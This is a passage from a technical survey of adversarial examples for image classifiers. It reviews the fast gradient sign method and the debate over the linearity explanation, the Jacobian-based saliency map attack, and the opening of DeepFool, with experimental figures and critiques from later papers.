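where b is a constant. The quantity y(w · x + b) is the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The loss rises whenever the margin falls, and the margin is linear in x, so the sign step gives the most damaging perturbation in the whole budget. It lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the loss becomes

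log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b)))

(The printed version multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y as well, which is correct only for the class y = 1.)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained such a classifier to tell MNIST's 3s from its 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the digits perturbed with ε = 0.25, so almost every digit had a margin smaller than ε‖w‖₁.

### Results on networks

It was less obvious that the same step would work on a deep network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy expected it to, because designers deliberately make networks nearly linear. A ReLU unit is linear on either side of zero, and a maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input, is piecewise linear. Even people who use curved activation functions such as the sigmoid tune their networks to operate mostly on the steep, fairly straight part of the curve, since training stalls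 where the curve is flat.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Ensemble of 12 maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
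| RBF network, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

On MNIST, the budget of 0.25 per pixel is a quarter of the range from black to white, a change anyone can see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so a change of less than half the range shouldn't matter, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. If every pixel moves by 0.25, the perturbation has an L2 length of 7, about four times what the L-BFGS search needed for the networks with two hidden layers a year earlier. The CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 after preprocessing, so the budget of 0.1 there is a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the brightness range.

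The best-known example uses a much smaller perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled the result a gibbon.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also moved an image of a handwritten 4 back and forth along the sign direction and plotted all ten logits. The plots were visibly made of straight pieces. Once the predicted label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε, which is further evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

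### Testing other explanations

The lower half of the table reports tests of rival ideas. One idea was that each network has its own quirks, which should cancel out when many networks vote. The ensemble of 12 maxout networks, trained from different random seeds, got 91.1% of digits wrong when the attack targeted the whole ensemble. When the attack targeted just one member, the ensemble still got 87.9% wrong, about three percentage points less.

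Generative models, which learn what real digits look like as well as how to separate them, can also be fooled. One hypothesis was that such models would not be confident about altered digits, but the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), a generative model, misclassified 97.5% of adversarial digits and only 0.88% of ordinary ones. The authors acknowledge that other kinds of generative training might do better.

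The radial basis function (RBF) network tests the linear explanation more directly, because its units aren't roughly linear. An RBF unit responds strongly near one centre in the space of images, and its response falls towards zero in every direction away from that centre, whereas a linear unit's output becomes more extreme the further the input moves. Under attack the RBF network still got 55.4% of digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. The authors call such networks naturally immune because they have low confidence when fooled, but they aren't immune under the definition of an adversarial example used here, which requires only a wrong label.

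The models differed in the same way on pure noise. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy fed the MNIST classifiers 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made this error 98.35% of the time, the softmax classifier 59.8% and the RBF network never. This noise lies far from any real digit, where a linear function takes extreme values and an RBF unit's output is close to zero.

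The obvious remedy would be to build deep networks from RBF-like units. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried several designs with quadratic units, but every one that resisted the attack had high training error. They concluded that networks are easy to attack for the same reason they are easy to train. The experiments fit that conclusion, though a failure to train one family of models in 2014 is weak evidence for a general law.

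### Training on the attack

A linear classifier can't be flat around each training image and still give different images different scores, but a network with a hidden layer can in principle, because with enough units it can approximate any continuous function. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy therefore thought the usual criticism of deep networks was misplaced. Deep networks could represent a function that resists attack, but nothing in ordinary training favors such a function.

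To supply the reason, they trained on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial loss:

½ loss(θ, x, y) + ½ loss(θ, x + ε sign(g), y)

The program recomputes g from the latest weights at every step, so the adversarial images always target the current network. L-BFGS was too slow to generate new images this often.

For logistic regression, the adversarial half of this loss is the formula above with ε‖w‖₁ inside it, which resembles L1 weight decay, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. Weight decay adds its penalty to the loss, where it stays however large the margin is, but adversarial training subtracts the penalty from the margin, so it stops mattering once the margin is large. Weight decay also overestimates the damage an attacker can do to a network with many classes and layers, because no single perturbation lines up with all the weights at once. On MNIST, adversarial training worked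 well with ε = 0.25, whereas an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer was so strong that training error stayed above 5%.

Adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits, reducing the test error of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. The authors then widened the network's layers from 240 units to 1,600 and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. The average test error over five runs was 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the wider network overfitted and had a test error of 1.14%.

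The effect on the attack itself was much larger. Error on adversarial digits with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The authors also tried each network's adversarial images on the other:

| Images made against | Error of the ordinary network | Error of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| the ordinary network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| the adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

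The right-hand column shows a result that the paper doesn't discuss: images made against the ordinary network fooled the trained network slightly more often than images made from the trained network's own gradient. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, given the same limit on perturbation size. One gradient step therefore wasn't finding the worst perturbation for the trained network, and 17.9% is a lower limit on its worst-case error. The corresponding robust accuracy, 82.1%, applies to this one attack. Later adversarial training used attacks that take many small steps. When the trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

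The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so training can't account for how the attack will change when the weights change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried smoother perturbations that allow this, such as adding the scaled gradient itself, but training on these helped the networks much less. They also tried perturbing the hidden layers, as Szegedy and colleagues had recommended. When activations were unbounded, training made them very large, and the perturbation became small by comparison. It was therefore usually better to perturb the input.

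### Why random noise doesn't do the same job

To test whether any disturbance of that size during training would have helped, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained control maxout networks on digits with random noise added within the same L-infinity bound. They then attacked these networks with the fast gradient sign method.

| Added during training | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
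|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| ε or −ε at random in each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| A random value between −ε and ε in each pixel | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Fast gradient sign perturbations | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Noise left the networks about as easy to fool as before. The first-order change in the loss is g · r, and its expected value is zero if each entry of r is as likely to be positive as negative. To first order, about half of the noisy images are easier for the network than the originals, and the rest are only slightly harder.

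In the linear example with 784 equal weights, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by 1.96, which is 28 standard deviations of the random shift. Half that shift is still 14 standard deviations, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random signs, puts the chance of a random perturbation reaching it at less than 1 in 10⁴². MNIST has 60,000 training images, so no feasible amount of training on noise would include even one image perturbed halfway to the worst case.

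Adversarial training covers the same set of perturbed images as training with random noise, but selects the ones that are hard to classify. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy describe it as mining for hard examples among the noisy inputs. Their controls are the clearest early experiment on the difference between worst-case and average-case sensitivity, because they changed only the direction of the perturbation and kept its size limit, the type of model and the data the same.

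### Directions that networks share

The linear explanation also accounts for transfer. Any perturbation with a clearly positive product g · r will raise the loss if it is long enough, and such perturbations fill a broad region. If another network has a roughly similar gradient, many of the same perturbations will work on it. If errors occurred only in tiny pockets, there would be little reason for two separately trained networks to have them at the same points. The linear explanation fits the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues in which lengthening a perturbation, without changing its direction, greatly increased its effect on other networks.

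When different models misclassify the same adversarial example, they also often agree on the wrong label. To explain this, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hypothesised that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier would be similar if trained on different samples of the data, because learning algorithms generalise.

They tested the idea by making adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and giving the ones that fooled it to two models without hidden layers. The softmax classifier, which is linear up to its final softmax, chose the maxout network's wrong label for 54.6% of these digits. The RBF network did so for only 16.0%, partly because it misclassified fewer of them. Among the digits that each model also misclassified, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.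 Dividing the first pair of figures by the second shows that about 65% of the digits that fooled the maxout network also fooled the softmax classifier, and about 29% fooled the RBF network.

The RBF network's 54.3% is a fairer baseline than the roughly 11% agreement expected from random guessing among nine wrong labels, because some digits look alike and any two models that misread a 4 are likely to call it a 9. The 84.6% agreement is well above both. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy claim that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but doesn't explain all of the shared mistakes. The result supports this claim for small models on MNIST.

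### Is linearity the cause?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected first to the dimension argument. The shift w · r grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does the score w · x, provided the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, so their ratio stays constant.

To demonstrate this, they enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies d by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Changing the label of 99% of the digits took a perturbation of L2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. In both cases, this is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, and the digits looked equally altered.

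This objection is good against the claim that more pixels automatically make a classifier easier to fool, but weaker against the comparison with random noise. The score of an enlarged digit grows with d because the new pixels nearly repeat their neighbours, so their contributions add up as the attacker's do. Random contributions still cancel, so the gap between aligned and random perturbations still widens with the square root of d.

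Their next example is a pair of artificial classes for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would then be undecided too. The input has 10,000 dimensions and the classifier is linear, so linearity in high dimensions isn't enough to produce adversarial examples, contrary to the 2014 paper's claim.

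Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise because the boundary lies too close to the data. Real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose two classes are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with almost no variation in the second coordinate. A vertical boundary through the origin separates them, and an attacker starting from (1, 0) has to move a distance of 1. If the boundary is tilted by 81 degrees, nearly every point stays on its correct side, because the data barely varies in the second coordinate. But the distance from (1, 0) to the boundary falls to the cosine of 81 degrees, or 0.16, and the shortest route runs mostly along the second coordinate, which represents a direction in which real images hardly differ. In Tanay and Griffin's calculation, with variances of 1 and 0.000001, tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 changes the label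 of only 0.2% of the points.

They attribute the boundary's tilt to overfitting, since a direction in which the data vary little can still help to separate a few awkward training images. They trained linear support vector machines on the 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, the pressure to keep the weights small. They measured tilt as the angle between the learned weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. With the strongest regularisation, the angle was about 4 degrees. With weak regularisation, it reached about 83 degrees, the weights looked like random static, and the adversarial perturbations became smaller, as they are for deep networks on photographs. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength of regularisation.

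For linear classifiers this is convincing. The extension to deep networks is a hypothesis, as the authors say, and some of the earlier evidence is against a simple version of it. The maxout network was trained with dropout, a strong regulariser, and was still wrong on 89.4% of adversarial digits. Szegedy and colleagues had found some transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which overfitting to particular images doesn't explain. Regularisation didn't always help even in the linear case. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data before training so that every direction had equal variance, the regularised classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ fooled it.

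### Counting the linear pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, examined the method's assumption that a network is linear around an image. They devised an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line through image space crosses from one linear piece of a ReLU network into another. If the assumption held, the line from an image to its fast gradient sign counterpart should stay within one piece.

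It crossed many, and usually more than a line of equal length in a random direction. They ran the comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one of the two sets of results, the median ratio for normally trained networks was 1.36, with the middle half of the images between 0.99 and 1.76. For about a quarter of the images, the line in the attack direction crossed no more than the random one.

Many small bends may not matter if the slope stays much the same. Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way, and found an average error of more than 250%. They concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation was false.

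The 250% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. They describe the gradient behind it as the one the fast gradient sign method uses, which is the gradient of the loss. The length of that gradient changes even for a linear classifier. In logistic regression, it is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(margin)). As the margin falls from 3 to 0, the gradient grows more than tenfold, an error of over 900%, but its direction never changes and the attack remains exact. The attack needs the loss to keep rising along the chosen direction, which can happen even when the gradient changes a good deal.

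They also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since the resistant networks should then be less linear, but they are more linear. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found the same pattern by measuring the curvature of decision boundaries on CIFAR-10. The boundaries curved more in the directions attacks use than in random ones, and adversarial training flattened them.

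### What is left of the linear explanation

"Too steep" describes the weakness better than "too linear". A perfectly linear function is safe if ε times the sum of its absolute weights is smaller than the correct class's lead, as it is for the black and white half-images at any budget below 0.5. None of the critics disputes the arithmetic by which coordinated changes add up while random ones mostly cancel. This arithmetic explains why a network can tolerate noise and fail under attack, but not why training produces gradients that are so large in total compared with the lead.

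The claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions has also held up. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary mostly stayed close in the directions between these. They take this as evidence that adversarial examples do not lie in isolated pockets. However, 50 directions are a small share of the 3,072 input dimensions. They also left out sampled directions in which the boundary lay beyond the range of valid pixel values, up to 60% of them for the normally trained network.

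Researchers now disagree about what should replace linearity as the cause. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network reaches that confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples have a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while natural images of one class have a dimension of about 10 by the same measure. They argue that a set that fills so much of the space must pass close to every image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension.

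The correlation is informative, but the two measurements are not fully independent. If a network becomes confident after a small step from noise, the samples are still mostly noise, which spreads over every dimension, so the short distance partly explains the high dimension. The setup also resembles an experiment in the 2014 paper, in which a single gradient step from Gaussian noise reached a chosen CIFAR-10 class 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes.

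Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say there is no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. For ResNet18, a larger network, they report only that adversarial training changed superposition, so the causal claim is weaker there.

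Linear models remain useful for theory. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) analyses how a linear classifier's error under attack changes as it becomes more overparameterised, meaning that it has more adjustable weights than the data requires. The standard measure of this error rose with overparameterisation, and it rose in the same way when a nonlinear network replaced the linear classifier on the same artificial data.

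Some researchers also still assume the original idea in their work. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a study of how to alter images so that networks learn little useful from them, measures how linear a network is by how much its accuracy drops under the fast gradient sign method. By that measure an adversarially trained network would count as highly nonlinear, but Sotoudeh and Thakur counted its linear pieces and found it more linear than an ordinary network.

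## Changing few pixels to reach a chosen class: Papernot and colleagues, 2016

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount and accepts any wrong label that results. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed an attack in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance and tries to reach it by changing as few inputs as possible. The attacker may set each of those inputs to any valid value. This attack is usually called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. The paper went online in 2015 and appeared at a security conference in 2016.

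This attack tries to keep the L0 norm small, but it lets each changed pixel take any value from black to white. That is an odd choice for photographs, because a few bright dots can be easier to see than a faint haze. But Papernot and colleagues also had in mind inputs such as malicious programs, which an attacker can't change slightly everywhere. Spammers face a similar restriction because they have to change whole words.

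### Goals and knowledge

Papernot and colleagues sort attackers by what they want and what they know. They list four goals:

- confidence reduction, which makes the classifier less sure of its label
- misclassification, which accepts any wrong class
- targeted misclassification, which produces some input, possibly meaningless static, that the network assigns to a chosen class
- source/target misclassification, which alters a particular input so that the network assigns it to a chosen class.

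Most later papers call the last goal simply a targeted attack, and it is the one JSMA pursues.

They rank attackers' knowledge in five levels. The strongest attacker has the training data and the whole network, including its weights. The second has the network but not the data, which is all that JSMA needs. The third has similar training data and can train a substitute network. The fourth can submit inputs and observe the outputs, like Lowd and Meek's spammer with a test account. The weakest has only a fixed collection of inputs and outputs.

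### The forward derivative

Papernot and colleagues call the Jacobian of the network's outputs the "forward derivative". To compute it, they start at the input and differentiate the first hidden layer with respect to a pixel, use the result to differentiate the second layer, and continue to the output. Backpropagation applies the chain rule in the other direction and gives the same values.

The Jacobian keeps the derivatives for each class separate, so the attacker can choose how to combine them instead of using the combination fixed by a loss function. Papernot and colleagues call this much more powerful than the earlier gradient techniques, but whether it is depends on how the attacker uses the extra derivatives.

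They first demonstrate the derivative on a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output. They trained it on 1,000 examples to compute logical AND, which should give 1 only if both inputs are 1. Inputs round to the nearest whole number, so (1, 0.37) and (1, 0.43) both count as (1, 0), for which the right answer is 0. The network outputs 0.11 for the first and 0.95 for the second. Raising the second input by 0.06 (the paper prints 0.05) therefore flips the answer, and the average slope of the output between the two points is 14.

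The output, plotted against the two inputs, has a low flat region and a high flat region with a steep slope between them. The derivative is large only on the slope. It is nearly zero when either input is close to 0, so the attacker knows not to waste effort there.

The example is a little misleading because this network has its wall at about 0.4 when it should be at 0.5. A network with an equally steep wall in the right place would have no adversarial examples under the rounding rule. The derivative shows where the output changes quickly, but deciding whether the change is a mistake requires some other standard.

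### Scoring the pixels

For each pixel i, let aᵢ be the derivative of the target class's score, and let bᵢ be the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' scores. The adversarial saliency map gives the pixel this value:

S(i) = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and otherwise S(i) = aᵢ × |bᵢ|

A pixel gets a nonzero score only if brightening it raises the target class's output and lowers the sum of the other classes' outputs. One of the other outputs may still rise, as long as the sum falls. A second map, for attackers who darken pixels, reverses both conditions.

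Papernot and colleagues found that very few pixels pass this test individually, so they score pairs, adding the two a values and the two b values before applying the same rule. Here is one scoring step with invented derivatives for three pixels:

| Pixels raised | a (target class) | b (other classes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 8 | −1.5 | 12 |
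| 1 and 3 | 2.5 | −6 | 15 |
| 2 and 3 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 15.75 |

Pixel 2 fails alone because it slightly raises the other classes, and pixel 3 fails because it slightly lowers the target. When they are paired, each offsets the other's unwanted effect, and the pair scores higher than either pair that includes pixel 1, the only pixel that passes alone.

Multiplying a by |b| favors pairs for which the two are similar in size. Pixels 1 and 2 have the lowest score of the three pairs, even though they would raise the target relative to the other classes by the most in total (9.5, against 8 for the winning pair). The sum b also does not show which rival is falling, although the label depends only on the target and its strongest rival. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target by 10 and the least likely class by 15. The attack rejects this pixel, even though the least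 likely class has no chance of becoming the label.

For each pixel, the map uses only the derivative of the target's score and the derivative of the sum of the other scores. Two backward passes would compute both for every pixel, so the attack does not require the full Jacobian.

### The loop

The attack repeats four steps:

1. Compute the derivatives at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still in the search and take the best.
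3. Change both pixels by a fixed amount θ.
4. Stop if the network now outputs the target class, if the number of changed pixels has reached the cap, or if no pixels remain.

In the main experiments θ is 1, so the attack sets each chosen pixel to white and removes it from the search. It can change at most 14.5% of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, which after rounding allows 56 rounds of two pixels each, or 112 pixels. It never reverses a change. It recomputes the derivatives after every round, but within a round it uses the slope at a pixel's current value to predict the effect of moving that pixel all the way to white.

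### Results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits, that was 99.41% accurate on the MNIST test set. They first used one digit from each class, with no limit on the number of pixels changed, and the attack reached all 90 combinations of source and target. They also started from a completely black image. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the result looked like the target digit, which they took as a sign that the saliency map picks out pixels relevant to the class. Carlini and Wagner later repeated this with a stronger attack and got no recognisable digits, so the shapes probably appeared partly because JSMA changed more pixels than necessary.

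For the main test, they took 10,000 digits each from the training, validation and test sets and tried to get each digit misclassified as each of the nine other digits. Of these 270,000 attempts, 97.10% succeeded. A successful attack changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32, and took less than a second. With the failures included, the average was 4.44%.

Darkening pixels worked less well, with a success rate of 64.7% over 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening removes information the network needs to classify the image. A simpler explanation may be that most of an MNIST image is already black, so the attacker has fewer pixels to darken.

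A perturbation that changes few pixels can still have a large L2 length. Changing 32 pixels from black to white gives a length of 5.7, more than three times the length Szegedy and colleagues needed for their small MNIST networks. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, measured the trade-off between pixel count and length with a variant of the attack that accepts any wrong class and can brighten or darken pixels. With full-size changes, it altered 14.9 pixels on average, at an L2 length of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 per pixel, it altered 31.5 pixels, but the length fell to 1.71.

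### Hard and easy digits

The attack's success depended on the source and target digits. The easy sources were 1, 7 and 9, and the hard ones were 0, 2 and 8. The easy targets were 0, 8 and 9, and the hard ones were 1 and 7. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that difficult pairs needed more changes to leave the source class, but a similar number after that to reach the target. They link this to the network being more confident about some digits than others, which explains the differences between sources better than those between targets. The targets may also differ because the attack in this experiment only adds ink, and it is hard to turn a 0 into a 1 that way.

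To compare pairs of classes, they define a hardness measure. They run the attack with several caps, plot the average share of pixels changed against the success rate, and take the area under the curve:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

where s is the source class, t the target class, τ the success rate and ε the average distortion at that rate. Suppose three caps give success rates of 20%, 60% and 90%, with distortions of 1%, 3% and 5%. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.4 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2%. Papernot and colleagues used nine caps from 0.3% to 38.3%, with 9,000 adversarial digits for each.

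The formula would wrongly give a hardness of zero to a pair for which the attack never succeeded, because there would be no area under that pair's curve. This hardly matters on MNIST, where nearly every attack succeeds at the larger caps, but it would make the measure unreliable for a network that resists the attack.

To help a defender estimate hardness before an attack, Papernot and colleagues define "adversarial distance" as 1 minus the share of pixels with a nonzero score in the first round, though in practice they count pixel pairs. If 30% of the pairs score above zero, the distance is 0.7, and values nearer 1 predict a harder attack. They judged the measure accurate enough on 1,000 digits, mainly by comparing its grid of class pairs with the hardness grid. The measure counts the pixel pairs that would help the attack but ignores how much each would help.

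### What people could still read

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images | Judged to be a digit | Digit named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Altered, up to 14.29% of pixels | 95% | 90% |
| Altered, more than 14.29% of pixels | – | 71% |

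The 14.29% threshold is 112 of the 784 pixels, the most the attack could change under its cap. Most of the adversarial digits therefore remained readable, though people made about twice as many mistakes on them as on the originals.

Papernot and colleagues go further and claim that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but they never asked participants whether an image looked tampered with, and white specks on a black background are easy to see. They also noticed that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always larger in adversarial digits than in clean ones, so a very simple program could have told them apart.

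### How much depended on the network

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, reran JSMA with the same cap on a LeNet that they had trained differently. It succeeded in 87.34% of attempts on test digits and needed 44.63 pixels on average. Their network's test accuracy was 99.49%, hardly better than the original's 99.41%. On a second, slightly less accurate LeNet that they trained, the success rate on the first 1,000 test digits was 96.7%, close to the published 97.10%. The published rate thus reflects one trained network as much as the attack, and test accuracy does little to predict the difference. On a CIFAR-10 network, with a cap that allowed the same number of rounds, JSMA succeeded 84.91% of the time.

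Both groups also tried adding a fixed set of adversarial digits to the training data. The attacker then had to change more pixels but still usually succeeded. Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 digits, after which the success rate fell by 7.2% and the average distortion rose by 37.5%. In the later study, adding 20,000 digits lowered JSMA's success rate from 87.34% to 77.94%.

### Logits or probabilities

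Papernot and colleagues computed the Jacobian from the logits because the extreme derivatives of the softmax probabilities made their saliency maps less accurate.

Softmax probabilities always sum to 1, so if changing a pixel raises the target's probability, the other probabilities fall by the same total amount. This makes b equal to −a for every pixel, so the two conditions become one, the score becomes a², and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest a. Increasing these pixels would also reduce the cross-entropy loss for the target class fastest, because the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, and dividing every entry by the same number doesn't change their order. With softmax outputs, the saliency map therefore adds no information beyond the loss gradient.

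When computed from logits, the saliency map does differ from the loss gradient, but this isn't clearly an advantage. The map gives every rival class equal weight, however improbable. Combey and colleagues multiplied each rival's derivative by that rival's probability, and on the same test digits the success rate rose from 87.34% to 96.98% while the average number of changed pixels fell to 38.10. A further variant, which also gives more weight to pixels whose values can increase further, reached 98.68% with 35.50 pixels. The loss gradient already weights rival classes by their probabilities, so adding these weights made the attack more similar to the gradient method it was meant to improve on.

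Direct comparisons of the two versions give conflicting results. For the easiest target class on MNIST, Wiyatno and Xu needed an average of 17.9 pixels with probabilities and 52.0 with logits. Carlini and Wagner needed 17 with probabilities and 20 with logits, but for random targets on CIFAR-10 they needed fewer changes with logits (58) than with probabilities (110).

One clear advantage of logits is that they don't saturate. Defensive distillation, a defence from the same period, trains a network so that its logits become very large, and the derivatives of the probabilities then round to zero. Wiyatno and Xu found that the softmax version of JSMA fooled a distilled MNIST network on 0.1% of digits and the logit version on all of them. Carlini and Wagner had reported that both versions fail, and Wiyatno and Xu note the contradiction but don't resolve it.

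### Larger images and later sparse attacks

Scoring pairs takes a lot of computation for large images. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ImageNet network with 268,203 input values and estimated that the pair search would take about 2³⁶ (nearly 70 billion) operations per round. Without the search, JSMA's success rate dropped sharply, so they recorded it as always failing on ImageNet. This seems too harsh for the softmax version, which needs only the two largest derivatives and can find them in one pass through a list.

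Their own L0 attack works in the other direction, starting with every pixel free to change and repeatedly freezing the one that contributes least. For random targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, against 45 and 56 for the two versions of JSMA, and it also succeeded on ImageNet. But Combey and colleagues found that it took more than an hour and a half to produce nine adversarial versions of one CIFAR-10 image, compared with 100 seconds for their variants of JSMA.

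Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) point out in *σ-zero* that finding the minimum number of changes is NP-hard, so every practical attack approximates it. Their attack replaces the count of changed values with a smooth function that gradient descent can minimize. Each change r contributes r²/(r² + σ), with σ = 0.001, so a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Since this leaves many tiny changes, the attack also sets every change below a threshold to zero, adjusting the threshold as it runs.

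*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares recent sparse attacks at fixed budgets. Its own method, GRS, keeps a set of changed pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It uses the gradient to choose candidate swaps, but makes a swap only if the true loss improves. The baseline, sparse-AutoAttack, runs three attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds. The figures below are robust accuracies for ordinary networks, so lower means a stronger attack.

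| Network | Pixels changed | σ-zero | sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5 of 1,024 | 26.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 of 1,024 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20 of 50,176 | – | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 of 50,176 | 5.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100 of 50,176 | – | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Fifty pixels are 0.1% of an ImageNet crop, whereas JSMA changed 4% of the pixels in an MNIST digit. The comparison is loose because the ImageNet attacks accept any wrong class, can change all three colours of a pixel, and were tested on different networks. σ-zero is also at a disadvantage here because it is designed to find the smallest perturbation, not to succeed within a fixed number of pixels.

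The same paper measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of a full-size pixel change. JSMA relies on this prediction in every round. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attack, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was −0.09. When the researchers made GRS accept every swap without checking the loss, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points. JSMA also accepts every change and never reverses one, which plausibly explains why it needs so many pixels. But the correlations come from searches that had already run for up to 1,000 steps and used up the easy improvements, so JSMA's first few choices may rest on better predictions.

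## The smallest change that alters the label: Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2016

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced an attack of the same name, mainly to measure how far an image lies from the nearest image with a different label. Researchers could then use that distance to compare the robustness of different networks. The fast gradient sign method shows only how often a perturbation of a fixed size succeeds, and JSMA shows only how many pixels one particular search had to change. *DeepFool* went online in 2015 and appeared at a computer vision conference in 2016.

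### Robustness as a distance

They define the robustness of a network at an image x as the L2 length of the shortest perturbation that changes its label:

Δ(x) = minimum of ‖r‖₂, subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

This is the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed, except that any new label will do. To score a whole network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each image's distance by the length of the image itself and average over the test set:

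ρ = average of Δ(x) / ‖x‖₂

If an image has length 50 and a perturbation of length 0.5 changes its label, that image contributes 0.01. Dividing by ‖x‖₂ adjusts for image size, since an image's length also grows with its number of pixels. The division introduces a smaller distortion, because a mostly black digit has a short vector, so the same perturbation counts for more on it than on a bright photograph.

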